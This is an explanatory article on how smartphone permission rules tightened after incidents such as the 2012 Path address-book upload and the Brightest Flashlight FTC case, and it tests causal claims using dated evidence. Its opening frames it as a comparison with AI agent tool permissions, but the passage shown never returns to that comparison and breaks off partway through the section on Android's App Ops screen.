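# Incidents that led to stricter smartphone permissions, and whether AI agent tools will follow the same course

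## How phones sort permissions, and how to tell whether an incident changed them

An app permission is a named right that an app must hold before a phone's operating system lets it use a resource such as the contacts list, the microphone or the owner's location. Google's Android and Apple's iOS, the two systems on nearly all smartphones, both opened to outside developers in 2008, and both companies have since restricted apps' access to many resources. Some of those changes followed public scandals, the best known of which began in 2012, when it came out that Path, a small social network, was uploading its users' address books. The same kind of sorting has now started for AI agents, whose tools (the functions an agent calls to read a file, send mail or delete a database) also need rules on what may run without a person's approval. To judge whether the phone record shows that such rules tighten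 only after harm, we need to know what the rules were before each scandal, and whether the scandal caused the change or only came before it.

### How the two systems began

Each Android app runs in isolation, under its own identity. By default, it cannot read the user's contacts, open a network connection or keep the phone awake, according to *System Permissions*, a page of Google's developer documentation from before 2015. An app that needs more has to list the permissions it wants in its manifest, a file that ships inside the app. When the app later asks a system service for something, such as the phone's position, the service checks whether the app holds the matching permission. If it does not, the call normally fails with a security error. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018) describes this enforcement as largely the same under the older and newer rules. However,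 the way an app gets a permission has changed.

Whether Android asks the user about a permission depends on its protection level, a label whose main values have survived from Android's early years. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation site for app makers, a "normal" permission opens isolated features with minimal risk to other apps, the system or the user, and the system grants it at installation without asking. A "dangerous" permission opens private data or control over the device, so the user has a say. The system grants a "signature" permission without asking the user, but only to apps that carry the same certificate as the app or system that defines it. The Android Open Source Project, which publishes the system's source code, gives setting the wallpaper as an example of a normal permission and reading the calendar as a dangerous one. An archived version of Android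 Developers' reference page *&lt;permission&gt;* has a fourth level, "signatureOrSystem", which was also open to apps that came with the phone's system software. Google has since deprecated that level.

The definition of "dangerous" allows the system to show the user a request and ask for confirmation, or to take some other approach, and it doesn't specify when or how to ask. For Android's first seven years, the system asked once, at installation, by showing a list of permissions. The user had to accept the whole list or go without the app, and an installed app could use its permissions at any time. Google chose not to ask again while the app was in use. *System Permissions* explained that such a run-time prompt "complicates the user experience to the detriment of security". Google reversed that position in 2015.

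The old list grouped requests under headings such as "Your location" and "Services that cost you money", and the sample warning for the phone-call permission mentioned unexpected calls on the bill. So Google had risk classes, and some idea of the harms behind them, before any of the scandals. This matters for the claim about harm because in several of the later cases the class stayed the same while the way it was treated changed.

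Apple's App Store, by contrast, opened in July 2008 with no permission list at installation. Apple reviewed each app before it went on sale, and the phone asked users for permission the first time an app requested their location. For almost everything else, including the address book, it did not ask. An iPhone user in 2010 therefore got no notice that an app could read their contacts, while an Android user could at least see that an app requested them, though the only way to refuse was not to install it.

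### Five ways to make a resource harder to reach

*The Android Platform Security Model (2023)* (2019) states the principle behind Android's design as "an action should only happen if all involved parties consent to it". *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists the user, the developer and the platform as the parties whose consent matters. A reclassification is any change that makes a resource harder for apps to obtain. It usually either gives a say to a party that had none or asks the user again at a better moment. Reclassifications have taken five forms.

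The clearest change is a new prompt asking the user to approve something that apps used to take freely. Android 10 added one for step counts and other physical activity data, which have needed their own permission ever since.

Another form is a split, either of a permission group or of a single permission. Android bundles related permissions into groups, which the user sees as one request, to keep the number of questions down. AICP's *Android permissions for system developers*, a copy of Google's internal guidance kept by a project that builds its own variant of Android, explains that once an app holds one permission in a group, the system grants it the others on request without asking the user. When Google moves a permission into a new group, as it did with the call log in Android 9, apps therefore have to ask for it separately. Google split a single permission in Android 11. An app that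 targets that version now needs a permission for phone numbers to read the phone's own number, where the broader one for "phone state" used to be enough.

The third form is asking the user later. In 2015, Android 6.0 moved every dangerous permission from the installation list to a prompt shown while the app is running.

Store approval, by contrast, happens outside the phone. For certain permissions, the app store accepts an app only if it accepts the developer's stated reason for requesting them. Google Play checks apps this way when they use Android's accessibility interface, which lets an app read the screen and press buttons for the user. Android Authority, a news site, describes the measures as "mostly bureaucratic".

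The last form is an operating-system allowlist. Android 10 introduced hard-restricted permissions, such as those for text messages and call logs. A user can grant one to an app only if the system or the installer (the program that puts the app on the phone, usually Google Play) has put the app on the allowlist, and users cannot add apps to it themselves.

The operating system enforces all of these except store approval, and phone makers cannot opt out. The rules that the Android Open Source Project sets for them forbid them to omit, alter or ignore any permission, and a standard test suite checks for consistency. Even so, each form has its gaps:

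- Apps that already hold a permission tend to keep it. Whatever a user had granted under Android 5 stayed in force after the update to Android 6.0. The user could now revoke it in the settings, but AICP's copy of the guidance concedes that few users ever go back over such choices.
- Apps that run the phone's basic functions get some permissions without a prompt. The default dialler can start out with access to contacts, text messages and the microphone.
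- Store approval does not touch apps from outside the store. Since Android 13 the operating system has covered part of that gap by making it hard to switch on accessibility access for an app that the user installed from, say, an e-mail attachment.
- The allowlist is only as strict as the installer. On phones that moved from Android 9 to Android 10, the system put every existing request for a hard-restricted permission on the list. An installer that never sets a list leaves everything allowed.

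### The target API level, and why old apps keep old rules

Google built the largest gap on Android on purpose. Each version of Android has a whole-number API level, such as 1 for Android 1.0, 23 for Android 6.0 and 37 for Android 17. Every app also has a target API level, which identifies the version the developer built and tested it for. If the phone runs a newer version, the system can turn on what Android Developers' *&lt;uses-sdk&gt;* calls compatibility behaviours, so that the app keeps working as its developer expects.

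This is because a developer who wrote an app in 2013 could assume that an installed app held every permission it had asked for, and so had no reason to write code to handle a refusal. If the phone suddenly refused, the app would crash. To keep older apps working, Android can automatically add a permission to them when Google starts requiring it for something that didn't need one before. It did so as early as API level 4, when writing to shared storage first required a permission and apps that targeted level 3 or lower received it automatically. When a user revokes a permission from an app that targets a level below 23, the app's request fails silently instead of returning an error the app can't handle.

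Android Developers sorts the changes in each release into those that affect all apps on the new version and those that affect only apps targeting it. This distinction determines how much a reclassification achieves on the day it ships. Android Developers lists the call-log group of Android 9 among the changes for all apps. Android 11 had both kinds of change. Android Developers describes an "Only this time" option that appeared in every app's prompts, while the automatic reset of permissions in unused apps applied only to apps targeting Android 11. The newest case, Android 17's local network permission, applies only to apps targeting Android 17. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, users who have already granted another permission in the "nearby devices" group will not be prompted for it.

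Some malware exploits the exemption for old apps by declaring a target level of 22, which keeps it under the installation-time rules, according to Android Developers' *동작 변경사항*, the Korean edition of the list of changes in Android 15. Google restricted such apps gradually. Android 10 began to warn users when they first opened an app that targeted level 22 or below. Android 14, released in 2023, was the first version to refuse to install apps that target a level below 23, according to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, and Android 15 raised the minimum to 24. However, a phone that upgrades to Android 15 keeps the older apps already on it.

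Since 31 August 2026, Google Play has also required new phone apps and updates to target Android 16, according to Android Developers. New users can install an existing app that targets Android 14 or lower only if their phone's Android version is no newer than the app's target. Developers who need more time can ask for an extension to 1 November. These deadlines move every year, and for many permission changes they are the closest thing to a date when the new rule starts to apply to apps people already use.

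### Five dates and three grades of evidence

A trigger incident is a publicly reported misuse or harm that is said to have caused a reclassification. That causal claim may be wrong, because people readily link a scandal and a rule change that happened in the same year. Five dates help to check it.

1. The first public warning, when someone publishes the fact that apps can reach the resource too easily.
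2. The exposure of the incident, when the public learns that a particular app has done it.
3. The platform's commitment, meaning the earliest dated trace of a decision to make the change. This may be a press statement, but it may also be an early test version for developers, a line of code or an internal memo.
4. The release of the operating-system version or store rule that contains the change.
5. The day the rule binds existing apps, which on Android may be years after the release, or may never fully arrive.

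The order of exposure and commitment matters most, because the incident can have caused the decision only if exposure came first. Even then, more evidence is needed to show that it did. A long gap between warning and exposure supports the view that platforms wait for harm, since the platform could have acted on the warning and did not. The gap between release and binding shows how long people with old apps went without the protection.

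Evidence that an incident changed a permission rule comes in three grades. The cause is *stated* if the platform names the incident as a reason for the change. It is *indicated* if the platform does not name the incident, but internal records or close timing point to it. The evidence is *sequence only* if the rule changed after the incident and nothing else connects the two.

Even a stated cause deserves some suspicion. A company facing criticism has reason to present a change it had already planned as a response to an incident, and one that fears lawsuits has reason not to mention the incident. Release notes are also a poor guide because they tend to include a change's purpose but not its history. For example, Google says the local network permission stops malicious apps from using the network to track people covertly, which describes a kind of abuse but doesn't identify a particular incident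 as the cause.

### An invented example

Suppose a phone maker lets any app read the calendar without asking, and the following happens.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March, year 1 | A university group publishes a warning that any app can copy the calendar |
| November, year 1 | The phone maker's engineers approve a calendar prompt for the next yearly version; nobody outside knows |
| March, year 2 | The company gives developers a test version that contains the prompt; the press ignores it |
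| 6 May, year 2 | A newspaper reveals that a recipe app has been selling its users' medical appointments to an insurer |
| 8 May, year 2 | The company's chief executive promises to protect calendars |
| September, year 2 | The new version ships, with the prompt for apps that target it |
| August, year 4 | The store stops accepting updates from apps with an older target level |

The recipe app did not cause the company to add the new prompt, because the test version shows that the company had committed to it in March, two months before the app was exposed. Newspaper readers would conclude otherwise, since the company promised the change two days after the outrage in May and released the prompt in September. The university's warning is a more likely cause, but the public record shows only that the warning came first. The link would become indicated if the engineers' approval became public and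 cited the university's paper.

The incident may still have changed which apps the prompt covered. Suppose the test version in March had exempted older apps, but the September version applied the prompt to every app on the phone. The company would then have widened the rule after the newspaper story, and that timing would make the incident an indicated cause of the wider coverage, though still not of the prompt itself. If the release notes named the recipe app, the incident would count as a stated cause of the wider coverage.

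This mistake is easy to make because phone systems get a major new version about once a year, and developers see test versions months ahead. A release will nearly always follow a spring scandal, and it will usually include some tightening that was already under way. Even a careful check can miss the mistake. If the company had published no test version, the earliest public trace of a commitment would have been the chief executive's promise on 8 May. The timing would have strongly suggested that the incident led to the change, and the case would have been rated "indicated". Only the unpublished approval from November could have shown that the rating was wrong.

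## 2012: the Path address-book upload and the iPhone contacts prompt

Apple had public warnings about apps' access to the iPhone's address book for about two years before the scandal of February 2012. In 2010 the Mac developer Michael Tsai wrote on his blog that he did not understand why iOS made "such a big deal about permission to access location data" when any app could read his address book, photos and clipboard and upload them. He quoted the remark in *Path Uploads Your Entire iPhone Address Book to Its Servers* (2012) as the scandal broke.

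In 2011, Egele, Kruegel and colleagues, in *PiOS*, looked for iPhone apps that sent sensitive data to a third party without the user's consent. They had no source code, so their tool analysed the compiled apps. It mapped the possible routes through each app's code, searched for routes from a function that reads sensitive data to one that uses the network, and checked whether the data travelled along them. They ran it on 825 free apps from the App Store and 582 from Cydia, an unofficial store that works only on phones whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions.

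Five of the 1,407 apps could send address-book data over the network. Facebook's app told users about it clearly, two others sent only what the user had picked, and another looked up missing contact pictures on Facebook. The fifth, the social network Gowalla, let users choose which friends to invite, but its invitation screen sent every name and e-mail address in the book to Gowalla before they had chosen anyone. Five is probably an undercount, because the researchers counted any interaction with the user between reading the data and sending it as a proper warning.

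They reported Gowalla to Apple through the store's "Report a problem" link. Apple told them to discuss their privacy concerns with the developer. So at least a year before anyone wrote about Path's address-book upload, Apple had a detailed report of an approved app doing much the same thing.

Apple had reacted differently in November 2009, when it removed every app made by Storm8, a games company, because the apps sent users' phone numbers to Storm8's servers. According to Egele and colleagues, the incident prompted Apple's reviewers to begin rejecting any app that read the setting where iOS kept the phone number. This tightened the rules after harm, but very narrowly, since apps could still read the address book, which holds other people's numbers.

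### How Thampi found the upload

Path was a social network on which users shared "moments" with at most 150 friends. In *Path uploads your entire iPhone address book to its servers* (2012), Arun Thampi, a developer in Singapore, described finding the upload by accident. He wanted to build a Mac version of Path for a hackathon and began by watching what the iPhone app sent to the company's servers.

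He used mitmproxy, a computer program that displays the requests a phone sends to the internet and passes them on. He changed the phone's Wi-Fi settings so that all its traffic went through the computer. This works even with encrypted traffic if the phone's owner sets the phone to trust mitmproxy. When he created an account, the app sent his name, gender and password, then fetched his home feed. Next it sent his whole address book, with full names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, to an address ending in "contacts/add".

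Thampi could not remember giving permission for this, so he created a new account and tried again. The result was the same, which made it unlikely that he had agreed and forgotten. He wrote that he was not accusing Path of anything nefarious, but he found it "a little creepy" and wondered how many other apps did it too. He dated the post 8 February 2012, Singapore time. Dubost (2012) quoted it in a message to a privacy mailing list on the afternoon of 7 February, United States time.

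Path's chief executive, Dave Morin, replied in the comments. He said that Path uploaded the address book to help users find their friends and to tell them when friends joined, and for "nothing more". He also said that the company had "proactively" added an opt-in to its Android app a few weeks earlier, and that version 2.0.6 of the iPhone app, which was waiting for Apple's approval, would have the same opt-in. If that is right, Path had decided to ask its users before Thampi exposed the uploads, and the scandal at most sped up the new version. The only evidence for the earlier decision is Morin's own account, which he had a strong reason to give once the uploads were exposed, although any user of the Android app could have checked for the opt-in.

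On 8 February Morin apologised on the company's blog. Path deleted all the contact data it had collected and released the iPhone version with the opt-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Path apologizes for saving iPhone contacts, wipes data, updates app* (2012). VentureBeat reported that Morin also said Path had always encrypted the data in transit and had used it only to suggest friends. His November 2010 statement that Path "does not retain or store any of your information in any way", which Tsai quotes from the news site Gawker, did not help his credibility. Morin said the statement had been accurate when he made it.

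### Other apps, and a rule that Apple did not enforce

Thampi's method was easy to copy, and reporters and developers soon tried it on other apps. VentureBeat, as Tsai quotes it, found that Facebook, Twitter, Foursquare, Instagram, Foodspotting, Yelp and Gowalla uploaded phone numbers or e-mail addresses from the address book to find friends. Some did not ask first, and Foodspotting appeared to send the data unencrypted.

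Twitter's app waited for the user to tap "Find friends", then said it would "Scan your Contacts", but did not say that Twitter would keep the data for 18 months. The company acknowledged this retention to the Los Angeles Times (*Twitter stores full iPhone contact list for 18 months, after scan*). It first said that it stored names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers, then corrected this to exclude names. It promised to change the wording to "Upload your contacts" on the iPhone and "Import your contacts" on Android. Instagram added a request for consent without announcing it, according to The Next Web's *Congress sends letter to Apple questioning the Path debacle, developer data access* (2012).

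It is less certain how common the practice was. The most repeated claim came from Dustin Curtis, a blogger, who said that 13 of 15 developers of popular apps had told him they kept databases with millions of contact records. *iOS apps and your address book*, a post on Jason Kottke's blog, noted that press tests were finding nothing near that ratio. The two are not strictly comparable, because app tests show only what leaves the phone, while Curtis had asked what developers kept. But he had promised his sources anonymity, so nobody could check his figure, which still appeared in a letter from Congress.

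Path's upload went against Apple's review guidelines, which already forbade apps to transmit data about a user without that person's permission, yet the app had been in the App Store for over a year. In June 2010 Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, had told a conference that the company had rejected "a lot of apps" that wanted to take people's personal data. But reviewers could not easily see an upload of the kind Thampi found, because it happened in the background and served a feature that users wanted. Egele and colleagues had already found no sign that review made much difference. Four of the 825 App Store apps they studied had code that could send address-book data over the network, compared with one of the 582 from Cydia, which did not review apps.

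### Eight days from exposure to promise

On 15 February two Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Henry Waxman and G. K. Butterfield, wrote to Tim Cook, who had succeeded Jobs. They asked how Apple decided whether an app met its privacy criteria, how many apps transmitted information from the address book, and how many of those asked the user first. They also asked why Apple let users turn off location access for each app but not access to contacts. Engadget's *iPhone address book issue prompts response from Apple* (2012) gives the letter in full.

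That same day, Apple spokesman Tom Neumayr told the press that apps that collected or transmitted contact data without prior permission violated the company's guidelines. He promised that a future software release would require every app to get the user's explicit approval before reading contacts, as iOS already did for location. AFP's *Apple to seek safeguards for iPhone contact lists* (2012) places Apple's statement after the letter, and Infosecurity Magazine describes it as a response to the letter.

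By the five-date test, the order of events supports a causal claim, since the exposure came on 7 or 8 February and Apple's commitment on 15 February. Neumayr did not name Path in his statement, so Path falls just short of a stated cause, but he was answering reporters' questions about the reports it set off, which makes it a strong case of an indicated cause. Congress's part is less clear. Apple is unlikely to have decided to change its operating system within a few hours of receiving a letter with a reply deadline of 29 February. More likely, it decided during the week of bad press, and the letter helped determine the day of the announcement. Engineers may also have started on a prompt before Thampi's post, which would fit Neumayr's phrase "we're working to make this even better". If so, the scandal brought forward the announcement but not the decision, as in the invented calendar case.

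Apple was less forthcoming with Congress. Cook's reply of 2 March did not give the numbers Waxman and Butterfield had asked for, according to MediaPost's *Lawmakers Request Meeting With Apple Over Privacy*. He wrote that Apple received over 26,000 apps for review each week and rejected about 30 per cent, that the "vast majority" of the 550,000 apps in the store did not collect users' data, and that Apple had recently worked with Path and others on the notice they gave users. On 14 March Waxman and Butterfield asked for a briefing in person. By then they were also worried about a newspaper report that apps could access users' photos. That month they also wrote to 34 app makers, noting that three other apps had added prompts around the time of the press tests. MacRumors' *Congressmen Send Inquiries to 34 App Developers Over Privacy Practices* (2012) reproduces the letter.

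Apple released iOS 6 in September 2012 with prompts for contacts, calendars, photos and reminders, which was more than Neumayr had promised. The evidence linking these prompts to the earlier incidents is strongest for contacts, because of Neumayr's promise. Photos had been the subject of a separate press report and a letter from Congress, but Apple had made no similar public commitment, so the link rests on timing. For calendars and reminders, the only evidence is that the prompts came afterward. Calendars had been open to any app in the same way as contacts, and it is quite plausible that Apple decided to cover all this personal data at once.

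MacRumors' *Path Reaches Settlement with FTC Over Address Book Privacy Concerns*, written in early 2013, attributes all the iOS 6 prompts to the scandal, including the one for location. Location doesn't belong on that list, because Egele and colleagues had recorded in 2011 that iOS already warned users about location and asked for permission. The contrast with contacts had puzzled Tsai in 2010. Articles like this lead people to credit a scandal with rules that existed before it.

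### What the prompt did, and what one yes released

The prompt worked like the one for location. The first time an app tried to read the address book, iOS withheld the data and showed a box with the app's name and buttons to allow or refuse access. iOS saved the answer, and the user could change it later in the phone's privacy settings. A developer could add a sentence explaining the request.

Because iOS displayed the prompt, developers could not omit or bury it. Path had written its own opt-in dialogue, and commenters on Tsai's blog who compared screenshots found that the English version said Path needed to send contacts to its server, while the Spanish version did not mention an upload. Apple applied the iOS 6 prompt to apps already on the phone as well as those written for the new version, whereas Google often limits new rules to apps that target the new API level. Devices too old to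 run iOS 6, such as the first iPad, never got the prompt.

In the week of the scandal, developers were already disputing how much a prompt would protect users. In *Address Book Security* (2012), the developer David Smith argued that a prompt would seem to make users' data safer but would change little in practice. He pointed to Android, where malicious apps had misused data that users had let them read. An app can have dozens of good reasons to ask for the address book, he wrote, and still misuse it afterwards. In *iOS address book should prompt users* (2012), Marco Arment, who made the reading app Instapaper, accepted most of this. He agreed that Apple could not stop a service from misusing data it had received, and that reviewers could not judge which fields an app really needed. But Apple could guarantee that no app read the address book without the user's knowledge, and Arment thought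 that worth having on its own.

The two were partly talking about different things. Smith was right that a prompt does not control what an app does with contacts once the user agrees. But it does make the app ask first, which Path had not done. With a prompt, a user opening Path 2.0 for the first time would have seen a request for contacts before using any friend-finding feature, and could have refused.

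A user who wanted to find friends would have said yes to the prompt. Path would then have received every entry in the address book, with all the fields it took before, although matching friends requires only a phone number or an e-mail address. The permission had no time limit, so the app could collect the address book again a month later. It also did not distinguish between reading the contacts on the phone and sending them to a server, a gap that Tsai noticed in Neumayr's statement on the day it came out. Twitter's users had already tapped a button to find their friends, so for them iOS 6 mostly added a second tap. The prompt did not affect Twitter's practice of keeping contacts for 18 months.

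The prompt also gave no say to the people listed in the address book, because a permission system that asks the phone's user has no way to ask them. Waxman and Butterfield had asked Apple whether it considered the entries to be the contact's data as well as the phone owner's. Magid (2012) made the same point in *App Privacy Issues Deeply Troubling*, that an upload potentially violates the privacy of everyone in the book.

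Some developers proposed hashing the entries before uploading them. Hashing turns each phone number into a scrambled code that is always the same for the same number, so a company can tell that two users have the same contact without receiving the number in readable form. This offers less protection than it seems to, because there are few enough phone numbers that a company can hash them all and look up the match. iOS 6 left developers to decide whether to hash contacts.

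### The FTC settlement

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, settled with Path at the start of February 2013. The $800,000 fine Path paid was not for taking address books, but news reports often combined the settlement's terms. MacRumors, for example, listed the fine in the same sentence as a privacy programme and 20 years of assessments, which reads as if the address-book upload had led to the fine.

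The FTC made two kinds of charge, one of which was deception over the address books. Version 2.0 of the iPhone app had an "Add Friends" feature with three options. Only one mentioned the user's contacts, but Path collected them whichever option the user chose. Its privacy policy also said that it automatically collected only items such as the IP address and browser type. Besides the names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses that Thampi had seen, the FTC listed postal addresses, Facebook and Twitter usernames and dates of birth, where the address book contained them. The app collected this data at first launch and each time a user signed back in, until 8 February 2012, according to the FTC's business blog.

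The other charge was that Path had broken the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parents' consent before a company collects personal information from children under 13. Path asked for birth dates at registration, so it knew that about 3,000 of its users were under 13. The $800,000 civil penalty was for this charge.

In its settlement with the FTC, Path agreed to set up a comprehensive privacy programme, have it independently assessed every other year for 20 years, and not misrepresent how it protected personal information. It paid no penalty for the address books, which it had already deleted. It also had to delete what it had collected from children under 13. The commissioners voted 5–0 for the settlement, which was not an admission that Path had broken the law. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when the FTC announced it.

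Both address-book counts depended on what Path had told its users, and the FTC took a similar approach later in 2013 against the maker of a flashlight app. This approach punishes false promises but sets no general rule on when an app may read contacts, so it could not replace the iOS 6 prompt, which had already been on phones for over four months when Path settled.

Users eventually got money for the uploads through private lawsuits. Marc Opperman and others sued Apple and 17 app developers in March 2012. Eight of the developers, including Twitter, Instagram, Yelp, Foursquare and the company that had been Path, agreed to pay a total of $5.3 million, according to Courthouse News. The court gave final approval on 27 March 2018, according to a filing by the law firm Kerr & Wagstaffe.

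### Android already had the permission

Android had a contacts permission, READ_CONTACTS, from its first version, and it appeared in the list that users accepted at installation. If the iPhone had trouble because it lacked such a permission, Android users should have been noticeably better off.

Android users do not seem to have been better protected than iPhone users in February 2012. Perlroth and Bilton (2012), in *Mobile Apps Take Data Without Permission*, found that makers of many of the most popular apps for both Apple and Android devices routinely gathered address books, and in some cases stored them on the makers' own computers. Anyone who had installed Path's Android app had already accepted a list of permissions that included contacts, yet Path thought it necessary to add an opt-in so that users would "clearly understand" what the app did. The list showed that the app could read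 their contacts, but not when it would do so or that the contacts would leave the phone.

Most people did not read the list anyway. *ProtectMyPrivacy* (Agarwal and Hall, 2013) cites interviews in which very few Android users looked at the permissions or understood them, and others just accepted them. The permission did protect people from apps that had not asked for it, and careful users could decline to install an app that had, though probably few did.

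Counts of how many apps read contacts in this period cover only the iPhone, and they differ widely. The highest comes from Bitdefender, which sells antivirus software, and appears in iClarified's *18.6% of iPhone Apps Access Your Address Book Without Permission* (2012). Agarwal and Hall collected theirs through ProtectMyPrivacy, a tool they built for unlocked iPhones. When an app tried to read private data, the tool let the user decide whether to allow it, and could give the app made-up data instead.

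| Source | Apps examined | Share of apps | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egele and colleagues, 2011 | 1,407 | 0.4% | Code that reads the address book and can send it out without a warning |
| Bitdefender, July 2012 | over 65,000 | 18.6% | Apps that access the address book |
| Agarwal and Hall, to December 2012 | 225,685 | 6.2% | Apps that read the address book on users' phones |

Most of the gap between the lowest figure and the others comes from what each study counted, since many apps read contacts without sending them anywhere. The difference between 6.2 and 18.6 per cent is harder to explain. Agarwal and Hall recorded what apps did while people were using them, so they would not have counted an app whose user never opened the relevant feature, which may explain some of the difference. Their sample is also by far the largest, but its 90,621 users were not typical, since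 they had unlocked their phones and installed a privacy tool. None of the three studies compares the iPhone before and after the prompt, so they can't show whether the prompt led developers to ask for contacts less often.

The new prompts in iOS 6 did not cover the phone's unique identifier, which advertisers could use to follow one person across many apps. In Agarwal and Hall's figures, 48.4 per cent of the apps read the identifier, nearly eight times as many as read the address book. Users' contacts had been in the headlines and in letters from Congress, while the identifier had been the main finding of *PiOS*, which reported a year before Path that more than half of apps leaked it.

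Their tool also offers some evidence on whether people will make these choices when asked at the right time. Users made 5.97 million decisions about individual apps, an average of 66 each, and accepted 67.1 per cent of the tool's recommendations, which it derived from other people's choices. Permission lists shown at installation had not received that sort of attention. But some of these users had unlocked their phones just to get the tool, so the result is better evidence of what willing people can do than of how most owners would respond.

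### Contacts in 2026

For twelve years, the iPhone's contacts prompt let users share either all of their contacts or none. Since iOS 18, released in September 2024, users who agree to share contacts can choose between the whole address book and a selection. An app given a selection sees only those entries, and the user can add more later. iPhones also have a contact picker, which iOS runs outside the app. It gives the app only the contact the user taps, and the app needs no permission to use it.

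Google has gone further in one respect. Android 17, the current version in late 2026, has a new contact picker in which an app can ask for particular fields, such as phone numbers only, and the user selects the people. The app gets temporary access to only those fields for those people, so a friend-finding feature could work without receiving anyone's postal address or birthday. Android has long had a simpler picker for single contacts, but the new one makes it practical to choose several at once.

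Even with the picker, an Android app can still request READ_CONTACTS, which gives it the whole address book if the user agrees. The iPhone also still offers full access, and many people will choose it because it is quicker than ticking names. On both systems, once an entry has reached a company's servers, no setting lets the phone's owner or the person listed take it back.

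## 2013 to 2015: the flashlight case and the move to run-time prompts

Android's installation list did little to protect Path's users, and the next well-known Android privacy case raised doubts about whether it protected location data either. According to the law firm Hunton, the FTC announced a proposed settlement on 5 December 2013 with Goldenshores Technologies, the maker of a free app called Brightest Flashlight. While the app lit the phone's screen and camera flash, it also sent advertising networks the phone's precise location and identifiers that let them track the phone over time.

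Goldenshores, a company in Moscow, Idaho, that Erik Geidl managed, had offered its flashlight app since at least February 2011. By May 2013 it ranked among the top free apps on Google Play and had tens of millions of downloads.

### What the flashlight's users could find out

The app's description in Google Play did not mention data, but the page also had Android's standard permission statements, which fill 19 screens of an exhibit to the FTC's *Complaint*. These statements showed that the app could read the phone's location, but not that the location would go to advertisers. The FTC accepted that the permissions notify people of the sensitive information an app may access, but objected that they "do not explain whether the application shares any information with third parties".

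Goldenshores wrote in its privacy policy that it might collect "diagnostic, technical and related information" to provide updates and support, but did not mention advertising networks. It repeated the clause about 14 screens into the licence agreement that users saw when they first opened the app.

Each screen of the agreement had an "Accept" and a "Refuse" button, but the app sent the location and the identifier whichever one the user pressed. It began sending them as soon as the user opened it, while the agreement was still on the screen. The FTC charged Goldenshores with deception for not mentioning third parties and for offering a choice that had no effect. As in the Path settlement, the charges were based on what the company had told its users. Goldenshores neither admitted nor denied them.

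### An order for one developer

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* bars Goldenshores and Geidl from misrepresenting how they collect, use or share personal data, or how much control users have over it. Before any of their apps first collects or sends a location, it must show a notice on a separate screen from the licence agreement and privacy policy, and the user must expressly agree. The notice must state that the app collects or sends the location, how and why, and who receives it, by name or by category. The company also had to delete the data it had collected through Brightest Flashlight within ten days. The order runs for at least 20 years and contains no fine, but the FTC noted that each later violation could cost up to $16,000.

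The commissioners voted 4–0 to accept the agreement and took public comments until 6 January 2014. They issued the complaint on 31 March 2014 and approved the final order, also by a 4–0 vote.

The order covered all of this company's future apps but not those of other developers. It didn't require Google to change the store page, the installation list or the operating system. In February 2013, FTC staff had advised platforms to get users' consent just before an app reads sensitive data such as location, but the advice was not binding. Location was already one of Android's "dangerous" permissions, so the case did not change any protection level.

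### How many people read the list

Before the FTC's announcement, Felt, Ha and colleagues at Berkeley had tested whether Android users noticed, understood and acted on the permission list shown at installation. Their study, *Android Permissions* (2012), found that the list had little effect.

In September 2011 researchers advertised a survey inside Android apps in the United States and Canada, offering a free song as a reward, and received 308 valid responses. In the survey, 17.5 per cent of respondents said they had looked at permissions before their last download. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so in October the researchers also watched 25 Android users install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. The participants thought the study was about how people choose apps. The researchers asked them to find and install a coupon app, then to describe the page they had just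 passed through. Of the 24 whose installation counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten had not looked but knew the list was there, and ten did not know it existed.

Both methods gave a figure of about 17 per cent, but the coffee-shop group had only 24 people, so the true share could be from 5 to 37 per cent. Three participants said they used to read permissions but had stopped, which is not surprising when about 90 per cent of apps showed a warning.

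Users also understood permissions poorly. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allows, and only eight of 302 got all three right. That result, often quoted as 3 per cent, understates what users knew, because an answer counted as correct only if the respondent ticked every right option and no wrong ones. Respondents ticked at least one right option in 53 per cent of answers. The coffee-shop interviews are stronger evidence of poor understanding. When the researchers asked participants whether a particular app on their phone could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of 25 answered correctly, which is no better than guessing.

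Google's wording caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the heading "Services that cost you money". In the survey, 30 people knew it let an app make calls, and 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card.

The list did help some people. Five of the 25 participants could describe an app they had decided not to install because of its permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that a minority like this might protect other users by complaining in reviews, since 22 of the 25 read reviews before installing. Brightest Flashlight still reached tens of millions of phones.

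The researchers advised against asking users about each permission separately for the time being, although these findings are an obvious argument for doing so. They reasoned that people who could not understand the list would not make better decisions by going through it item by item. They also doubted that prompts shown while an app is running would work much better, because many studies had found that people click through security dialogs that interrupt a task.

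A few weeks later, some of the same researchers published a more constructive proposal. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, argued that a platform should choose a way of asking for each permission on its own merits, and put the choices in order of how much attention they demand from the user:

1. If the user can easily undo the action, or its abuse would only be annoying, the system grants the permission automatically.
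2. If the user normally starts the action or can alter it, the system provides the control itself. For example, it shows a picker in which the user chooses some photos or contacts.
3. If neither applies, the system shows a run-time prompt.
4. If the app must be able to act later without the user there, such as a security app that wipes a stolen phone, the system warns the user at installation.

The researchers applied this to 83 permissions, drawn mainly from the phone systems of the day, after surveying 3,115 smartphone users about which abuses were serious. They found that 55 per cent of the permissions could be granted automatically, 23 per cent could be handled through system controls and 16 per cent through run-time prompts. Only 6 per cent needed a warning at installation, the method Android then used for all its permissions. They also warned that developers who can choose between a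 picker and a broad permission often choose the permission. This is also a risk for Android 17's contact picker.

### App Ops

Google had built a way to switch off individual permissions before the flashlight case became public. Android 4.3, released in July 2013, contained a hidden screen called App Ops, which listed each app's permissions with a switch beside most of them. Google included no easy way to open it, but independent developers soon published apps that opened it, according to Liliputing, a technology blog. Android 4.4, released that October, made the screen much harder to reach.

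In December, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, praised App Ops as a huge advance. It said that installing an Android app had until then been "an all-or-nothing proposition". It also complained that nobody could interpret the names of some permissions, such as "read phone state and identity". Felt and colleagues had asked 85 people about that permission in their survey, and four had given a fully correct answer.

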